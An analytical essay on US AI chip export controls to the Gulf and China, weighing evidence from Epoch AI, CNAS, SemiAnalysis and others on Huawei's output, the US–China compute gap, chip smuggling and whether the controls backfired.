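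Six months after the Journal's report, BIS wrote in its rule on the Emirates that it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. It justified the Emirates' new status by citing their military help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Those are real reasons, and Biden had already named the country a major defence partner in 2024. The money doesn't establish why officials approved the chips, but it would have been a conflict of interest worth investigating even if they had approved every chip on the merits.

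### Whether officials rejected the aim or the method

Trump's officials mostly objected to how Biden's officials had controlled chip sales to the Gulf, not to their aims. Both wanted American companies to run the data centres and Chinese companies to be kept out. Trump's officials dropped the caps and standard terms and went back to bargaining with one government at a time, which Biden's officials had abandoned as too slow. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). The UAE Embassy quotes him as expecting the Gulf's data centres to help the United States outdo China in spreading AI across Asia and Africa.

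China is a harder case than the Gulf because officials gave conflicting reasons for the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is Huang's platform argument. Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. To keep Chinese developers on American technology, a chip has to be better than what Huawei offers them, but the better it is, the more it helps the Chinese laboratories that the controls were meant to slow down. Selling the H200 accepts much more of that risk than selling the H20 did.

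Even so, officials withheld Blackwell chips from China, limited the volume of sales and excluded the military. In effect they returned to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had abandoned in 2022, under which China gets good chips but not the latest ones. By late 2026 they were also restricting rentals to Chinese companies. In its press release on that rule, BIS promised both to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keep China from evading the limits on shipments. The second promise suggests that the administration had not rejected the aim of denying compute to China.

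They seem to have rejected the belief that the next few years of computing power are too important to sell. Approving 100,000 H200s for a single Chinese company is hard to reconcile with Sacks's own remark about the value of a six-month lead.

The origin of the policy of selling to China is also hard to reconcile with the "doomer policy" charge. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET, the think tank founded with Open Philanthropy's money, had wanted to keep China dependent on American chips. The Trump administration's offer of the H200 was closer to their advice than Biden's 2022 ban, although by the time of the offer China was less willing to buy.

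## Whether the controls held China back

In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the export controls "a failure" and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025). Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in Biden's White House, disagreed. After Trump approved sales of the H200, McGuire argued in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

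If Huang is right, Chinese chips and models should have improved faster than they would have without the controls, while if McGuire is right, Chinese developers should be short of computing power. Both men are comparing the real China with one that nobody can observe, in which Nvidia kept selling its best chips there. Rapid progress at Huawei doesn't prove that the controls backfired, since Huawei might have progressed quickly anyway. A shortage of chips doesn't prove that the controls worked either, because a company may lack the money to buy more.

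The controls may also have had opposite effects on different parts of the industry. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while bans on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make.

### How many chips Huawei makes, and how good they are

Much of the best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. Open Philanthropy has been one of its main funders, so David Sacks might question its neutrality, but it publishes its methods and margins of error. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's study of the two companies. The study estimates how many chips Huawei can make from the memory it can get, then converts each company's output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total TPP.

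| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output in 2026 is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges, it would be 6%.

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. That is half the TPP of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but more than three times that of the H20. If an American company made the Ascend 950, it would need a licence to sell it in China.

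Huawei makes up for some of this weakness by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Price also helps. If the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, each dollar buys as much memory speed as it would with Nvidia's $40,000 B300, but less than a third as much processing power.

The controls on chipmaking equipment have slowed Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, but haven't held it at the level officials intended. BIS set the limit for logic chips at 16 nanometres in October 2022, and SMIC now mass-produces chips in the 7-nanometre class. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older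 ones, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade.

Memory is a tighter limit for now. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory than the high-bandwidth memory that BIS put on the control list in December 2024. About another third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes it in volume, though Huawei ships its own version without saying who manufactures it. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

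Critics of the controls can point to Huawei's growth instead. It reportedly made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, so its output has risen more than sevenfold in two years. In 2025 American officials estimated that it could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure. That gap supports Huang's claim that Washington underestimated Chinese chipmakers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) also reports that Huawei will release the training version of its next chip three quarters earlier than planned.

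But much of the growth to 2025 came from foreign-made parts. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of that year found processors made by TSMC and memory made by South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026. The growth therefore reflects Huawei's success in getting round the controls at least as much as the abilities of Chinese factories.

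Peddie reports that Huawei also acknowledges it can't make enough chips to meet demand. This weakens the backfire argument in the short run, because Nvidia's exit from the market doesn't by itself enable Huawei to produce more. Over a longer period, Nvidia's absence can still help Huawei by making investment in new factories safer and, as Huang's platform argument predicts, by bringing it developers. Figures from 2026 can't rule out these longer-term effects. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but official forecasts of Huawei's output have been wrong before.

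### Nvidia's lost market

Huang's favourite evidence is Nvidia's own loss of market share in China. "We went from 95% market share to 0%," he said in October 2025, adding that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

The fall is real, but Biden's rules alone don't explain its timing. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, two years after the first rule. Chinese companies also bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Trump administration stopped those sales in April 2025. When it allowed them again that summer, Chinese regulators told companies not to buy. The fall to zero that Huang described therefore followed decisions by the Biden, Trump and Xi governments, and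 he didn't say which he blamed.

It also describes Nvidia's legal sales, which are only one way for Chinese companies to get access to its chips. Even those sales later recovered a little. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China under the licences that Trump's officials began to allow in December 2025.

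Chinese companies have taken over much of the Chinese market that Nvidia lost. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to eventually hold 90% of the market.

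A company can hold a large share of a market and still sell few chips. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Huang had said China would spend about $50 billion a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because Huawei's chips are cheaper, but they don't suggest that Huawei has replaced what Nvidia would have sold.

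### China's drive for its own chips before 2022

China's campaign to make its own chips began before the controls, so the controls did not cause it. Beijing created its main chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a year before BIS stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputers. The government put about 204 billion yuan into a second round in 2019. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* recounts that Beijing also published a national plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

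American restrictions may still have made the campaign larger. The Big Fund's third round, in May 2024, was about 344 billion yuan, 69% more than the second, which was 47% more than the first. That is consistent with some acceleration, but three rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the second came after the United States had cut off ZTE and Fujian Jinhua. The fund's size is also weak evidence of how well officials spent it.

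The restrictions probably helped Chinese chipmakers more by raising demand for their chips than by increasing their funding. Subsidies had helped these companies build AI chips, but most Chinese developers didn't want them. In 2024, after a decade of subsidies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still placed large orders for Nvidia chips, even ones that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. American restrictions and then Beijing's instructions gave developers less choice. This is the best version of the claim that the controls backfired, and it applies to the limits on selling chips, not to the limits on selling chipmaking machines.

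### Are Chinese developers short of compute?

Some Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In a technical report of December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had used less computing power in training. Such statements can be self-serving, since a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker product, but a developer that wants customers and investors also has reasons to hide a shortage.

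Companies' behavior is better evidence. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still answered most users' requests on Western hardware. Smuggled Nvidia chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A company short only of money wouldn't pay that premium if it could buy the same chip legally, so the controls must also be restricting supply.

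The scale of Chinese data centres also suggests a shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to count and measure its cooling units, and from these estimated how much power its buildings could use. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the campus held 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Washington licensed some Chinese companies to buy 100,000 H200s each, and each of these purchases would have exceeded the central estimate for the whole campus.

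Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies lacked computing power because of limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that four American companies, including Microsoft, planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

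Without any controls, Chinese companies would therefore still have had fewer chips than American ones. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the shortage. The causes are also not independent, because a developer with too few chips can't serve many paying customers, and investors are less willing to finance data centres whose chips may never arrive.

### The gap between the best models

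Most recent estimates put Chinese models some months behind American ones. Dan Wang, a writer on China, puts the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Chan told the committee it was "several months or more". At the end of November 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a lead of three to six months stretching to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also warned of a gap of up to nine months. The last two estimates partly describe what analysts expect new restrictions to do, so they aren't yet evidence that the restrictions have worked.

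In the spring of 2026, however, Stanford University researchers wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", in a study quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a lead can be measured in test scores or in time. The best American and Chinese models may be a few points apart on a test even if an American model first reached the Chinese score six months earlier. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy. Whether six months is a small lead depends on how fast AI is improving.

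The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China made itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, the same as Wang's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one.

A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Sastry and colleagues had found that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months. If Chinese developers trained with a seventh as much and were equal in every other way, they would be behind by:

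log₂(7) × 6 months ≈ 17 months

The estimated gap is about half that. The calculation can't be exact because companies also use chips to serve customers, which makes national totals a poor guide to the size of a single training run. Still, something seems to have helped Chinese developers keep up with far fewer chips.

The shortage of chips may have made Chinese developers more efficient. SemiAnalysis describes how they adapted, for example by handling more users' requests at once on each chip. The controls would have backfired if Chinese engineers found methods they would otherwise have missed. But DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish much of their work, so American companies with more chips can use the same methods, which limits any lasting advantage for China.

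Chinese developers may also have made up for some of the missing computing power by using American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which takes less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Parekh lists distillation, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad as the three American inputs that kept China close to the frontier. All three make the gap between American and Chinese models a poor test of chip controls, since a small gap may mean that chips matter less than officials thought or that Chinese developers had more help than the chip figures indicate.

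Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of their constraints and partly because of government policy. A company that concentrates on cheap models for factories may score poorly on a test of advanced mathematics even if it is meeting its own goals.

### How many restricted chips reached China

Chinese developers get restricted chips mainly through smugglers or by renting them abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

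Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled to China. The first adds up the missing or diverted chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by how much each is thought to sell. The methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents respectively, and the combined estimate is 660,000,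 or roughly a third of all China's AI computing power.

The weakest step is the adjustment for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, with a median of 25%. The final estimate therefore has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI bases its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but there is no particular reason why chip smugglers should be caught as often as tax evaders.

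The largest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, and is based on its own model of where chips go. On the day Huang resigned, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting those Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. On 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) supported the figure with public trade statistics in *No Red Flags*.

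Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China, so most of these servers evidently pass through other countries.

That alone is not evidence of smuggling, because the customs category also covers ordinary servers, which companies may sell to China freely and often ship through a third country. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 in 2026, far more than an ordinary server costs, so Nanos and colleagues conclude that many must contain advanced AI chips. They estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

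The inference from prices is reasonable, but it supports only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. Nvidia rates its standard server with eight B200 chips at up to 14.3 kilowatts, so they would use:

27,500 × 14.3 kilowatts ≈ 393 megawatts

That is about a quarter of the total. SemiAnalysis thinks the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, and says it has more evidence for paying subscribers. It benefits when people believe its data are important, and outsiders can't check the paywalled evidence. But it also has a reputation to protect with customers who trade on its figures, and its writers support only some restrictions on China, so they aren't simply arguing for stricter controls.

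Public trade data point in the same direction. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. That caution is appropriate, because an average or a gap in a customs category can't show what any particular shipment contained.

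| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled into China | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | Known cases, extrapolated |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | CNAS's estimate, projected forward |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Indictments, press reports and black-market sellers |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | A private model of chip shipments, with trade statistics |

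Comparing the last row with the others requires guessing which chips account for the 1.5 gigawatts. The total would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if they were all H100s, or about 2.1 million if they were all B200s. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of another year, in which smuggling may have grown. The estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table, since ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

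### Controls that failed and controls nobody enforced

Huang could say that China's access to chips on this scale proves the controls don't work, though he spent years saying there was no evidence of smuggling. Supporters of the controls reply that officials never seriously enforced them. C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, blames an "enforcement gap" and says its documented cases almost certainly understate the problem. Neither explanation covers renting, because a company that legally rented an H100 in Malaysia used a gap in the rule itself.

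The best way to tell a failed control from an unenforced one is to enforce it. If enforcement works, fewer chips should reach China and the black-market premium should rise. If it doesn't, smuggling should move to new countries after a short interruption, and prices should stay about the same. Officials would also have to consider the cost of enforcement, because a control that works only with thousands of inspectors may not be worth keeping.

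Something like this experiment began in November 2026. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks suspended loans for data-centre projects there, and that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The quick reaction suggests that companies had not felt much pressure before. But the effect may not last, since sellers may only be waiting to see how BIS applies its new rule.

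The same months could also test the backfire argument. Huang will have a much stronger case if Chinese developers lose most of their smuggled and rented chips and Huawei's output then rises far above Epoch AI's forecast. If the gap between Chinese and American models widens instead, that will support McGuire. The result may be hard to interpret, because American AI companies restricted distillation at about the same time and the two effects will be difficult to separate. Washington may also ease the pressure. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers a course between bargaining with Beijing and strict enforcement more likely than either.

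BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* cites a calculation that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China if it exported no chips there. The lower figure is close to the ratio between Nvidia's output and Huawei's. Analysts estimate that the American advantage today is seven or nine to one, which suggests that legal sales and leaks have together added a lot to the computing power Chinese developers can use.

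On the evidence so far, the controls on chipmaking machines and memory have held back Chinese chip production, and Chinese developers have less computing power than they want. But the controls have not kept Chinese models far behind, and they have probably strengthened Huawei in China. This evidence gives some support to both Huang and McGuire.

The controls' effect on China does not show why officials wrote them. An official who feared superintelligence might have written a control that happened to weaken the Chinese military, and one who thought only about missiles might have written a control that made Huawei rich. The people who drafted the October 2022 rule also could not have known what Huawei would produce in 2026. What they expected at the time would be evidence of their motives, but the number of H100s in China four years later is not.
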